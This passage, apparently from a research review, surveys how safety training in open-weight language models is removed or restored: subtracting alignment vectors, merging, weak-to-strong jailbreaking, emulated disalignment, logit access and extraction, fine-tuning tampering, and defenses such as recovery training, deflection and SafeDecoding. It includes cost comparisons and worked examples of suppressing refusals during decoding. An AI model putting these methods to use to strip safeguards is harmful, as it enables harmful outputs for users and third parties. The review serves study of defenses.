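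The evidence that a safety difference can be moved between such models comes from work that adds it. Further training often weakens a model's refusals, even when the training data are harmless. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, treated this damage as the subtraction of a safety vector and tried to repair it by adding the vector back, a method they call RESTA. They tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model for five purposes: following instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, writing code, and solving mathematical problems. Adding the same safety vector to each tuned model cut the share of unsafe answers, as judged by GPT-4 and averaged over three public sets of harmful questions, from 9.2% to 1.5%. In a second group of models, where they had trained only an adapter (a small set of extra weights that sits on top of the model), the share fell from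 18.6% to 5.1%.

A vector that adds refusals to five different models would probably remove some if an attacker subtracted it. But Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't use the alignment vector τ, the difference between a base model and its aligned version, which they point out mixes safety with helpfulness. They trained a copy of the chat model to answer harmful questions and used the difference between the chat model and that copy. Their result therefore supports the transfer of a purer safety vector, and only indirectly supports the transfer of τ.

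The repair also had side effects on newer models. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, compared RESTA with a method of their own that adds only the part of the safety vector lying in a small number of directions, which they pick by studying how the aligned model processes harmful requests. They trained Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) to sort news articles by topic and then restored safety in different ways:

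| | Qwen2.5: articles sorted correctly | Qwen2.5: AdvBench requests refused | Llama 3.1: articles sorted correctly | Llama 3.1: AdvBench requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After news training | 91% | 9% | 86% | 4% |
| Whole safety vector added (RESTA) | 92% | 99% | 69% | 51% |
| Selected part added (LSSF) | 92% | 100% | 85% | 100% |

Adding the whole vector worked almost perfectly on Qwen but badly on Llama, where it restored about half of the refusals and lowered accuracy by 17 points. On a harder sorting task, Llama's accuracy fell from 63% to 25%. The same arithmetic evidently gives very different results on different models, so a successful attack or defense on one model is a poor guide to results on another. The table also shows that an attacker may have little need for subtraction, since ordinary training on news articles had already removed nearly all refusals from both models.

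Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, give a reason to doubt that one vector can make every specialist model safe. They trained pairs of adapters in eight professional fields, one with safety examples in its training data and one without, and the difference within each pair was the correction that would make the second adapter safe. The corrections for different fields pointed in almost unrelated directions. A single vector may have worked in RESTA because Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired a chat model that had once refused harmful requests, whereas Arazzi and colleagues put their adapters on base models, which have no refusals to restore.

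### What the subtraction costs in ability

An attacker would like τ to contain only refusals. It contains more than that, but part of it might hold the safety training, and an attacker might be able to subtract that part alone.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They broke each model's alignment vector into directions and ranked them by how much of the change each accounted for. Then they trained the aligned model further, separately on mathematical problems and on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along the top-ranked directions. If those directions were specific to safety, they should have affected harmful behavior more than mathematical skill. But keeping the top directions preserved more of both the improvement in mathematics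 and the increase in harmfulness than keeping random directions did.

They also trained the models on a mixture of 80% mathematical problems and 20% harmful answers, and removed the part of the update that lay along the top directions. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together, and accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that a model's behavior is most sensitive to change along these directions, whatever the change's purpose. Subtracting along them should therefore reduce the model's ability as well as its refusals. They did not test this prediction, because they filtered later updates and never subtracted the alignment vector itself.

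Zhou, Qiu and colleagues claim the opposite, that the safety directions are separate from general ability, and their results on Llama 3.1 support this. The claims conflict, but the findings could both hold because the groups chose their directions differently. Ponkshe and colleagues took the largest directions in the weight change, while *LSSF* takes the directions that matter most when the model handles harmful requests. A small safety component could exist without being among the largest changes. *LSSF* also tests ability mostly on the task that each model had just learned, which is too narrow a test for its claim about general capabilities.

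In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) describe a mechanism that would make it more plausible to remove safety training cleanly. They studied small models trained on artificial data, with supporting tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3. They found that safety training makes a minimal change to certain layers, which sends unsafe requests into a region where those layers have almost no effect and leaves the processing of safe requests mostly alone. If safety training were always that specific, removing it would do little damage to the model's other abilities. But in their artificial setting, the models learned to follow instructions before safety training began, so the two changes were separate, whereas the difference between a published base model and its aligned version includes both.

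Training on harmful data seems to break safety in some way other than reversing alignment. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, compared the direction of harmful training in Llama 2 with the direction of the alignment vector. The cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.0006, so they were almost at right angles, whereas a simple reversal would give a value close to −1. Moving the weights some distance along the alignment direction left the model safe, but a much smaller move along the harmful direction did not. They also stress that random directions had a higher similarity, of 0.0085, but both figures are practically zero, as expected for unrelated directions among so many weights.

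A short training run on harmful examples therefore moves the weights out of the safe region by a much shorter path than the one back to the base model. This probably explains why it removes refusals but leaves the model's other skills largely intact, while subtracting τ removes everything that alignment added.

### Losing safety by merging models

People also subtract alignment without intending to. Model merging combines the weights of two or more models with the same architecture, usually to get the skills of all of them without further training. Suppose someone averages an aligned model with a specialist that was trained directly from the same base model:

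½ (θ_base + τ) + ½ (θ_base + δ) = θ_base + ½τ + ½δ

The average contains half of the specialist's training and half of the alignment vector. An attacker would get the same model by subtracting τ from the aligned model with λ = 0.5 and adding half of δ. Whether it still refuses depends on how far the safe region extends and whether δ pushes the model out of it.

Hammoud and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that popular merging methods pass on a model's misalignment along with its expertise. *AlignMerge* (2025) reports a small but important set of such failures. They are easy to miss because many of the answers score too low on a toxicity classifier to count as clear violations, even though the merged model's internal representations have moved away from those of the safe model it came from.

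Merging can also restore safety, because averaging a less aligned model with a more aligned one adds alignment to the first while diluting it in the second. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* blends Llama 3 specialists in medicine and finance with an alignment vector and reports large gains in safety with little or no loss of expertise. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) averages a model's weights from before and after specialist training, which reduces the loss of safety and improves performance on the specialist task. Raising the aligned model's share in the formula above from a half to three quarters keeps three quarters of τ but only a quarter of δ, so someone who merges models for their skills has a reason to choose proportions that weaken refusals.

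## What the attacks require and what they add to existing risks

Subtracting an alignment vector requires access to a model's weights. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking and emulated disalignment require only its next-token probabilities, at least in principle, and an ordinary jailbreak requires only the ability to send prompts. The access a developer gives therefore determines which of these attacks people can try. It also affects how much the attacks matter, since anyone who has the weights has simpler ways to remove refusals.

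### What each level of access allows

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, sort jailbreaks by how much of the model an attacker can see. White-box attacks use the model's internals, while black-box attacks use only its inputs and outputs. They call fine-tuning, or further training of the model, the most invasive white-box attack. They group weak-to-strong steering with attacks that need the output probabilities but don't train the target model.

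Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, blend or subtract its weights, read every logit and replace the decoding software. Both Zhao et al. and Zhou et al. ran all their experiments on open-weight models. Zhao et al. describe their attack as white-box and assume that the attacker runs the target model locally, although their formula uses only the target's predictions.

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking would also be possible if a company kept the weights on its own servers but returned a score for every token in the vocabulary and let the user choose the next token and have the model continue from it. Emulated disalignment would need the same access to the base model as well, and companies that sell an aligned model don't usually offer its base model. Such access is mostly hypothetical for commercial models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka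 and colleagues (2024) knew of no model run by a company for its customers that returned the complete list of logits.

Companies have more often returned the log probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. DExperts worked on GPT-3 with only the top 100, but GPT-3 was a base model, and the aim was to make bad tokens less likely. Lowering the probability of a token on the list is easier than raising the probability of one that is missing from it.

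A short list of log probabilities is least informative at the start of an answer, where safe and unsafe models disagree most about the likeliest tokens and the attack has the most to change. Suppose an aligned model begins its answer to a harmful request with one of five refusal openings 99.9% of the time, and "Sure" is its twentieth choice. A user who sees only the top five log probabilities sees only refusals, and multiplying those tokens' probabilities by the small models' ratios only changes which refusal ranks first.

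Neither attack works as published if the user sees only the model's text, but the user can still reword the prompt to try to get past refusals. Wu and colleagues cite an automated method in which one model writes and refines prompts for another. With 30 queries, it succeeded against GPT-4o up to 94% of the time.

| Access to the target | Attacks it allows |
|---|---|
| Weights | All of them; emulated disalignment and subtracting the alignment vector also need the base model |
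| Log probabilities of every token | Weak-to-strong jailbreaking; emulated disalignment if the base model is available on the same terms |
| Log probabilities of a few top tokens | At best, weakened versions of the two decoding attacks |
| Text only | Jailbreaks that work through the prompt |

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the company's interface, so a customer can change the weights without seeing the logits. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) points out that attackers can craft training data that passes the company's filters but still makes the model behave harmfully.

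### Why models from one family fit together

The helpers in weak-to-strong jailbreaking must share a vocabulary with the target. Vocabularies differ between developers, and Carlini and colleagues give 32,000 tokens for the Llama models of 2023 and about 100,000 for GPT-4. But a developer who releases a model in several sizes usually gives them all the same vocabulary, which lets it prepare the training text once and run every size on the same software. The Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights share one vocabulary, so the smallest can steer the largest.

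Later versions of a model keep its vocabulary too. The first and last layers of a language model have one set of weights for each token, so replacing the vocabulary would mean retraining those layers, which people who tune a model seldom have a reason to do. Vicuna and Alpaca therefore kept the Llama 1 vocabulary, and the 1.3-billion-weight model that researchers pruned from Llama 2 kept that model's vocabulary. In emulated disalignment, the two models almost automatically share a vocabulary because the aligned model is made from the base model.

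The need for a shared vocabulary gives some protection when a developer starts a new generation of models. Meta changed the vocabulary for Llama 3, so a Llama 2 helper can't steer a Llama 3 target directly, and Zhao and colleagues trained a new helper from the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. The requirement also protects a large model that has no small relatives, though less than it used to. Zhao and colleagues point to published techniques for aligning tokens between tokenizers, and Hayase and colleagues' method of converting predictions from tokens to bytes serves the same purpose. The attack and its published tests don't depend on these techniques, and we don't know how much of the effect would remain after the conversion.

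Even with a shared vocabulary, the difference between the small models may not be useful for steering the large one. If the developer trained the large model to refuse in different words, or to reason before it answers when the small ones don't, the small pair would change the probabilities of the wrong tokens. Models that the same developer aligned with the same data are the most likely to match in how they respond as well as in vocabulary.

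### Closed models

Neither paper tests its attack on a closed model. Zhao and colleagues say that their method should apply wherever a company reveals part of its model's logits, but later describe this as "theoretically feasible but unverified". Zhou and colleagues observe that users could see the log probabilities of GPT-4's five most likely tokens. They wonder whether this would be enough to undo the model's safety training, but leave the question for later work.

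An attacker would also have trouble obtaining the small models. The attack needs an unsafe model with the target's vocabulary, and when a whole model family is closed, its small members are closed as well.

In early 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that limited access to log probabilities reveals more than companies intended. Their attack worked on interfaces that returned either all the log probabilities or a restricted selection combined with logit bias, a feature that lets users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. They recovered the complete last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the ordinary interface for under $20, and estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost under $2,000. The last layer is a small part of a model, and having it doesn't remove any refusals. OpenAI approved the experiment in advance, and the researchers deleted the data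 afterward.

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) discusses how providers could prevent this kind of leak. Removing log probabilities doesn't fully solve the problem in theory, because other features of an interface can reveal the same information, though more slowly. Removing logit bias would be effective, since there was no known method of recovering the full output without it when the paper was written. But customers would lose a way to block unwanted tokens and control what the model writes. The paper also suggests changing the architecture of future models, which wouldn't help with those already in service.

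After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make it harder or more expensive. OpenAI has since narrowed access for its strongest models. Its general interface reference still lists log probabilities as something a developer can request, but according to its developer guide *Using GPT-6*, as of October 2026, they are available only when the model's reasoning is switched off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow that, so they return no log probabilities. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so customers can still get log probabilities from them with reasoning off. The same rule applies to the controls for randomness. The guide gives no reason for the rule, and OpenAI may have had little concern about decoding attacks when it made the change.

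Anthropic has a compatibility layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's interface use Claude models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists log probabilities, the number of top tokens to show, and logit bias as settings the layer ignores. Anthropic describes the layer as mainly a tool for testing and comparing models, so its limits alone don't show what the company's main interface offers.

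An outside user of the strongest OpenAI models gets only text, so the published forms of both attacks can't be run. Withholding log probabilities also hinders researchers, because the auditing methods that reverse or amplify a logit difference to find rare failures need the same numbers as the attacks. Zhou and colleagues describe the problem for closed models as balancing transparency about output probabilities against the risk of misuse.

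### The alternative of training the model directly

An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the target on harmful examples without a second or third model. Any estimate of the risk that the decoding attacks add has to start from how well fine-tuning works.

Hossain and colleagues built a standard test of how well safety training resists tampering. They ran nine attacks on each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, mostly from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Eight of the attacks trained the model further, on harmful data or on harmless data that can weaken refusals by accident. The ninth disturbed the model's internal representations as it ran. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lost no more than 10% of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. An automatic judge rated the answers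 from 0 to 1 for how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were. At least one attack produced a rating above 0.74 on every model, including the five with extra defenses.

The 10% limit matters because some attacks leave a model that answers everything but is useless. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, they found models that were rated harmful but may have lost the ability to give practical help. Zhao and colleagues set no such limit for weak-to-strong jailbreaking. None of the nine attacks in *TAMPERBENCH* steers the decoding, so it doesn't compare them with weak-to-strong jailbreaking. It does show that direct training can remove a small model's refusals while keeping most of its skill.

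Weak-to-strong jailbreaking needs about the same data as fine-tuning the large model directly. Zhao and colleagues trained their small unsafe model and the larger models they used for comparison on the same small set of harmful examples. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking reduces the size of the model that an attacker has to train, but it still requires training. The clearest advantage of emulated disalignment over both is that it needs no harmful training data.

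On the quality of the answers, Zhao and colleagues' comparison favors steering. On MaliciousInstruct, the trained and the steered models had nearly the same success rates, but the steered ones had higher harm scores from the reward model:

| Target, 13 billion weights | Trained directly | Steered by small models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.47 | 4.29 |
| Vicuna | 3.95 | 4.43 |
| Baichuan 2 | 4.05 | 5.01 |

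The gap was smaller on AdvBench. Because amplification exaggerates the unsafe model's preferences, steering would raise any score that increases with exaggeration, whether or not the answers were more useful. Zhao and colleagues themselves call fine-tuning the most effective way to jailbreak a model, because it can remove the safety training completely while keeping the model useful.

Fine-tuning also has a lasting effect. It produces a single altered model that runs at normal speed on ordinary software and that anyone with a copy can use. Wu and colleagues describe the effect of training as deeper and more durable than that of manipulating prompts. A steered model goes back to refusing once the two helpers are turned off, and anyone using the attack has to run all three models with modified decoding software. Steering is therefore less convenient to share, although the helpers are much smaller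 files than an altered copy of the target.

Fine-tuning and merging can also remove refusals by accident, whereas nobody is likely to assemble a safe and an unsafe helper by mistake.

### When small helpers are cheaper

Zhao and colleagues consider existing attacks extremely expensive against large targets, such as a model with 405 billion weights. Developers have since released open-weight models with about a trillion weights. By a rough calculation, whether small helper models would be cheaper against one of these depends on how much text the attacker wants to generate.

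Processing one token during training costs about three times as much as processing it in normal use, since the backward pass takes about twice the compute of the forward pass. Let N be the number of tokens that the training reads, counting repeats, and let T be the number of tokens that the attacker later generates. Let r be the size of one helper as a fraction of the target, measured by the weights that each uses per token. Taking the cost of running the target on one token as 1,

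extra cost of training the target = 3N

extra cost of steering = 3rN + 2rT

The first part of the steering cost is for training one helper, and the second is for running both helpers on every token of every answer. Steering is cheaper as long as

T < 3N(1 − r) ÷ 2r

The table applies this to helpers with 7 billion weights:

| Target | r | Steering is cheaper up to |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion weights | 54% | T = 1.3N |
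| 70 billion weights | 10% | T = 13.5N |
| 1 trillion weights, all used for each token | 0.7% | T = 213N |
| 1 trillion weights, 30 billion used for each token | 23% | T = 4.9N |

If fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model uses 100,000 tokens in total, steering takes less compute up to 1.35 million generated tokens, or about 2,700 answers of 500 tokens. Fine-tuning therefore saves compute only for someone who wants to generate text in bulk. It doesn't take much compute, though, since Zhao and colleagues estimate that it needs only about a hundred backward passes.

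The last two rows show that a model's total number of weights can be a poor guide to how much compute the helpers add in relative terms. Many of the largest open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. These models need far less compute than their size suggests, while two ordinary helpers need as much as before. The table's figure of 30 billion is illustrative, but with any number near it, the helpers add almost half to the compute for each token. Smaller helpers would add less, though they steered the target less reliably in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

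A stronger argument for steering is that it needs less memory than fine-tuning. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, and two helpers with 7 billion weights each add only 28. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model takes several times the 2,000 gigabytes, because the computer must also store a gradient and running averages for every weight. Small helpers would therefore be most useful to people who can run a very large model but can't train it this way.

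That group is probably smaller than it sounds, because an attacker can freeze the model and train only an adapter, as many developers routinely do. The extra memory for gradients is then modest. Hossain and colleagues list the adapter method LoRA among the techniques that make tampering increasingly accessible, along with abliteration, which edits out the internal signal associated with refusal and requires no training of the usual kind. They extended their experiments to models with 32 and 70 billion weights, so fine-tuning at the size of Zhao and colleagues' largest target is within reach of academic researchers.

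Neither route helps someone who can't run the target model. Both need enough memory to hold it, and a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fill 25 of the 80-gigabyte graphics processors that Zhao and colleagues used. Compressing the weights reduces that number for both routes.

### The risk that is there without the attacks

What an attacker can get from an open-weight model depends first on the model's capabilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), a report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The report describes a cycle in which closed models pull ahead and open ones such as DeepSeek's catch up within months. Hossain and colleagues put the lag in 2026 at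 only several months, and note that the leading closed developers have warned their models may be crossing thresholds for dangerous capability.

If that lag holds, abilities that companies now guard on their own servers will soon be in downloadable models. Restricting access to log probabilities won't protect those abilities then, because anyone with the weights can compute every logit. Özcan and colleagues stress that developers can't recall published weights and that people can get around the built-in safeguards with little cost or effort.

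All of this would be true even if nobody had invented weak-to-strong jailbreaking or emulated disalignment. The risk they add is only the harm they make possible or easier to cause.

These attacks probably add little to existing risks. Fine-tuning defeated the refusals of all 21 models in *TAMPERBENCH*, so an attacker who is willing to train a small helper could usually train a small target instead. For a larger target, only one person has to do the training. Once that person has removed the model's refusals and uploaded the result, others can simply download it. Özcan and colleagues count more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and at that scale altered versions of a popular model are easy to spread. It is also easy to get harmful answers from some open models without altering them. Vicuna answered most harmful requests without any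 attack, and Wu and colleagues found DeepSeek's models much more susceptible to hand-written jailbreak prompts than GPT-4 Turbo.

Those who worry more about the attacks note that one small unsafe model can steer several larger models that share its vocabulary. If a developer publishes a new large model with an old vocabulary, a small model that can steer it may already exist on the day of release, before anyone has had time to train an altered copy of the new model. Zhou and colleagues add that emulated disalignment is simple to distribute, since it consists of a formula and two models that are already public. They conclude that the AI community should reconsider openly releasing even safety-aligned models. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because their attack starts from a base model that already refuses little.

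The disagreement depends largely on how soon altered copies of the largest models appear and how good they are. If they appear within days and keep most of the original's ability, hardly anyone would bother to run three models at once. If training the largest models stays difficult for months, steering could matter during that time. The published experiments don't show which is more likely, because the largest target in either paper has 70 billion weights, which is small enough to train directly.

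The attacks could matter more if developers found a way to make open models resist fine-tuning. Today an attacker can choose the easiest of several methods, so blocking one does little. But a defense that only made the weights hard to retrain wouldn't prevent steering during decoding, which leaves the target's weights unchanged. Steering adds little to existing risks now, but it would then become the easiest attack left.

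Evidence of actual harm is scarcer than evidence of vulnerability. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that the world had "not yet witnessed widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models", and warned against taking this as a sign of safety. They mention one case in which people allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, although the license prohibited it. That case is not evidence that anyone has steered a model's decoding. Such steering would be difficult to detect from outside, because it happens on the attacker's own machine and leaves the published weights unchanged. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that it is rare.

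## Training models to withstand manipulated decoding

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control how people run it, so any protection against steering has to be trained into the weights before release. Someone who controls the decoding can suppress a refusal wherever it appears, even if the model has been trained to refuse at more points in an answer.

Suppose a developer has trained a large model so thoroughly that, twenty tokens into a harmful answer, it still gives 90% probability to a word that begins a refusal and 10% to a word that continues the answer. The two small models steering it have had no such training, and at this point the safe one gives the refusal word 2% and the unsafe one gives it 0.02%. (All these numbers are invented.) The KL divergence between the small models is only about 0.07, because both give the refusal word so little probability. But the unsafe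 model gives that word a hundredth of the safe model's probability, so steering with α = 1 cuts the large model's chance of refusing from 90% to about 8%. An attacker can also do without small models and lower the scores of refusal words at every step.

### Making harmful answers less likely

As a defense against their own attack, Zhao and colleagues used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting a model's weights to make example answers less probable. They applied it to the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model for 100 steps, using 200 harmful requests with harmful answers. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems, with one worked example in the prompt, fell from 32.2% to 31.5%. Accuracy on the truthfulness test fell by 0.04, which they describe as nearly no impact. If they scored that test from 0 to 1, as is common, the loss is four percentage points.

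The paper's introduction claims that the defense reduces the attack success rate by 20% but does not specify the attack. In the results section, the defense lowered the success rate by 20 to 40 percentage points for attacks that try many settings for the randomness of decoding, but by only 5 to 10 points for weak-to-strong jailbreaking. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking had succeeded about 99% of the time on this model, so the defended model still answered roughly nine in ten harmful requests.

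One reason may be that the training changes the wrong tokens. When Qi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on harmful answers, the gradient was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Gradient ascent uses the same gradient with the opposite sign, so it probably changes the opening most, where the model already refuses. That would help against random sampling, which succeeds when a sample happens not to open with a refusal, but much less against steering, which can multiply the odds of a compliant opening by a large factor.

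### Learning to turn back

Qi and colleagues designed a defense around their diagnosis that safety training mostly affects the opening of an answer. Each of their 256 "safety recovery examples" consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The model receives the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal. Half the time k is zero, which is ordinary refusal training. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100, so the harmful answer breaks off mid-sentence and an apology follows.

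Meta hasn't published its training process, so the researchers couldn't align a model from scratch this way. They trained the finished 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model further, and mixed in harmless instructions with the model's own original answers so that its ordinary behavior wouldn't drift. On harmful answers, the KL divergence from the base model rose well beyond the first few tokens. In a general test of helpfulness, the share of answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The attack success rates fell much more:

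| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix found by automatic search, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied randomness settings, 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied randomness settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The results against supplied openings are the most impressive, though the longest opening tested was 40 tokens, and training had covered openings of up to 100. These attacks don't interfere with the answer after the opening, so the model only has to start refusing at some later point and can then continue.

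### Answering a different question

*Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025) tested recovery training against its own attack, LogitsTrap, which forces a compliant opening and then interferes with later refusals by lowering the scores of words associated with refusing throughout the answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model rated each answer to the 520 AdvBench requests as safe or unsafe. The attack succeeded on 92.6% of requests with the original 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model and on 59.4% after recovery training. The training still helped, but far less than it had against supplied openings.

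Their own defense trains the model to respond to attacks with a harmless answer on a related topic, in a compliant tone, instead of refusing. Suppressing words such as "cannot" and "sorry" does not affect this answer, because it contains no refusal.

The training data are 3,400 pairs of answers, built from 100 harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct and 34 common phrases the researchers collected that signal compliance. GPT-4o rewrote each request as a harmless question on the same subject. For example, a request for ways to steal from a museum became a question about how museums protect their valuables. For each combination of request and phrase, a Mistral model wrote two answers that opened with the phrase. The preferred one answers the harmless question, and the rejected one answers the harmful request.

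The training minimizes a loss called contrastive preference optimization (CPO), averaged over the pairs:

loss = −log σ(β × [log p(harmless answer) − log p(harmful answer)]) − w × log p(harmless answer)

Here σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β and w are positive constants. The first term shrinks as the harmless answer becomes more likely relative to the harmful one, and the second shrinks as the probability of the harmless answer itself rises.

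Both answers in a pair have the same opening, so its probability cancels out of the first term of the loss. The model can reduce that term only by changing what it writes after it has begun to comply. In ordinary safety data, the good answer starts with a refusal and the bad one with "Sure", so the model can achieve almost all of the reduction in loss by changing its probabilities for the first token.

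The defense lowered the success rate of LogitsTrap on all three models that Rachidy and colleagues trained:

| Model | Original | After deflection training | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 92.6% | 34.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 89.3% | 8.5% | not tested |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 94.7% | 13.1% | not tested |

The gap between 34.9% and 8.5% is hard to interpret because the models differ in age, size and original training. The test requests differ from those in the training data, but the opening that LogitsTrap forces is nearly the same as one of the phrases the researchers trained on, so an attack that started the model's answer in some other way might do better. The sample answers from undefended models are full of misspellings and run-together words, probably because the attack penalizes many common words, so the original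 success rates may overstate how useful the answers were.

With the same data and configuration, direct preference optimization (DPO) left the Llama 3.2 model answering 72.6% of requests under attack, compared with 8.5% for CPO. The DPO loss depends on how far each answer's probability has moved from its value in a reference model, and it has no equivalent of the second term in the CPO loss. Training can therefore lower the DPO loss by making the harmful examples less likely, without making a deflecting answer likely. The experiment doesn't show whether this explains the gap, and DPO might also have done better with settings tuned for it.

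The trained models should still refuse harmful requests when nobody interferes with decoding. Rachidy and colleagues report that they mostly do, although refusals fell from 99.6% to 97.9% for Llama 2 and from 95.8% to 85.6% for Llama 3.2. The second term of the loss may have caused the drop, because it includes the opening and so rewards the model for starting to comply. The drop did not lead to more harmful answers, and the success rate of plain harmful requests on Llama 3.2 fell from 6.2% to zero.

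These refusal rates are not very reliable, however. The original Mistral model was counted as refusing 93.3% of plain requests, but the judge found 36.2% of its answers unsafe, so at least 29% of its answers must have been counted as both refusals and unsafe. The researchers identified refusals by looking for words such as "legal", "crime" and "consequences", which a harmful answer can easily contain.

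General ability changed little on four tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and arithmetic, but each has only 100 questions and would miss a small loss. Rachidy and colleagues give no figures on whether the models also deflect legitimate questions that sound alarming, such as a museum guard's question about how thieves work. Users may not notice that a deflection leaves their question unanswered, whereas a refusal makes it clear that the model won't answer.

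*Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) applies a similar idea to code by training the model on preference pairs that teach it to respond safely in code instead of refusing in words.

### Deflection against a small unsafe guide

Rachidy and colleagues didn't test their defense against weak-to-strong jailbreaking. LogitsTrap penalizes a fixed list of words, while a pair of small models can favor or penalize any word, depending on the context. Whether the defense would work probably depends on whether the small models have learned to deflect.

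Suppose the large model has begun a compliant answer, and its next word could lead to either the harmless topic or the harmful one. In the first case, the attacker uses small models that were not trained to deflect. In the second, the developer has trained the whole model family to deflect, and the attacker has made an unsafe copy of the smallest model. The numbers are invented, and α is 1.

| | Harmless word | Harmful word |
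|---|---|---|
| Large model, trained to deflect | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Case 1: small safe model | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Case 1: small unsafe model | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Case 1: result | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Case 2: small safe model | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Case 2: small unsafe model | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Case 2: result | 0.15 | 0.85 |

In the first case the small models nearly agree, because neither has learned to deflect and both are already complying. The ratio of their probabilities is therefore close to 1, and the large model's deflection remains mostly intact. Deflection has an advantage over a late refusal here because the small models disagree sharply about refusal words, even in the middle of an answer, but should mostly agree about ordinary words such as "alarm" or "camera".

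In the second case, the two small models differ in deflection training, so the formula reverses it along with their other differences. A developer who trains every model in a family to deflect would protect each of them against LogitsTrap, but would also give attackers what they need to undo the training in the largest one. Leaving the small models without deflection training would avoid this, but they would remain exposed to LogitsTrap. The same reasoning applies to recovery training, except that late refusals are vulnerable in both cases.

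Even the first case is less secure than the table suggests. The model chooses again at every word, so a 13% chance of a harmful word adds up over a paragraph. The training pairs also contain no answers that begin harmfully and then change course, so if steering pushed the first sentence into the harmful topic, the model might continue. Training on both kinds of example could help, but Rachidy and colleagues compared the two methods without combining them.

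Training the aligned model cannot protect against emulated disalignment, because the attack generates text from the base model. If the aligned model deflects throughout an answer, the attack's formula pushes the output away from deflection throughout that answer.

### Defenses in the decoding software

Other researchers have put the defense into the decoding software. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, train a copy of the model, called the expert, on refusals to 36 harmful requests. For the first two tokens of every answer, the software takes the tokens that both models rank highly and computes

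new probability = p_original + α × (p_expert − p_original)

and then rescales. From the third token on, the original model writes alone. This is close to the arithmetic of the attacks, though it uses probabilities in place of their logarithms and works toward refusal.

On Vicuna, the defense cut the success rates of six prompt-based jailbreaks from 40–100% to 0–9%, measured by a phrase test like the one Zhao and colleagues used. Generation took 7% longer. But the defense has the same weakness as the training it supplements, because it changes only the opening of a response. In 31 of 250 responses, the model first refused and then agreed.

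SafeDecoding has also done less well on newer models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, ran seven kinds of prompt-based jailbreak on Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. On average, the model resisted 31.0% of the attacks with no defense, 32.7% with SafeDecoding and 95.1% with their own method, SafeProbing. At a random fifth of the decoding steps, SafeProbing appends the start of a disclaimer to the text so far and checks how likely a specially trained copy of the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". If the probability is high enough, SafeProbing stops the answer and returns a refusal.

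In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) first tried subtracting an uncensored model's logits from those of an aligned Qwen2.5 model at every token, which is roughly weak-to-strong jailbreaking with the sign reversed. At full strength this cut harmful answers from 12.3% to 6.6%, but on answers that had needed no correction, a quality score based on comparisons with GPT-4o fell from 64.5 to nearly zero. Quality also suffered in emulated disalignment when α was too large.

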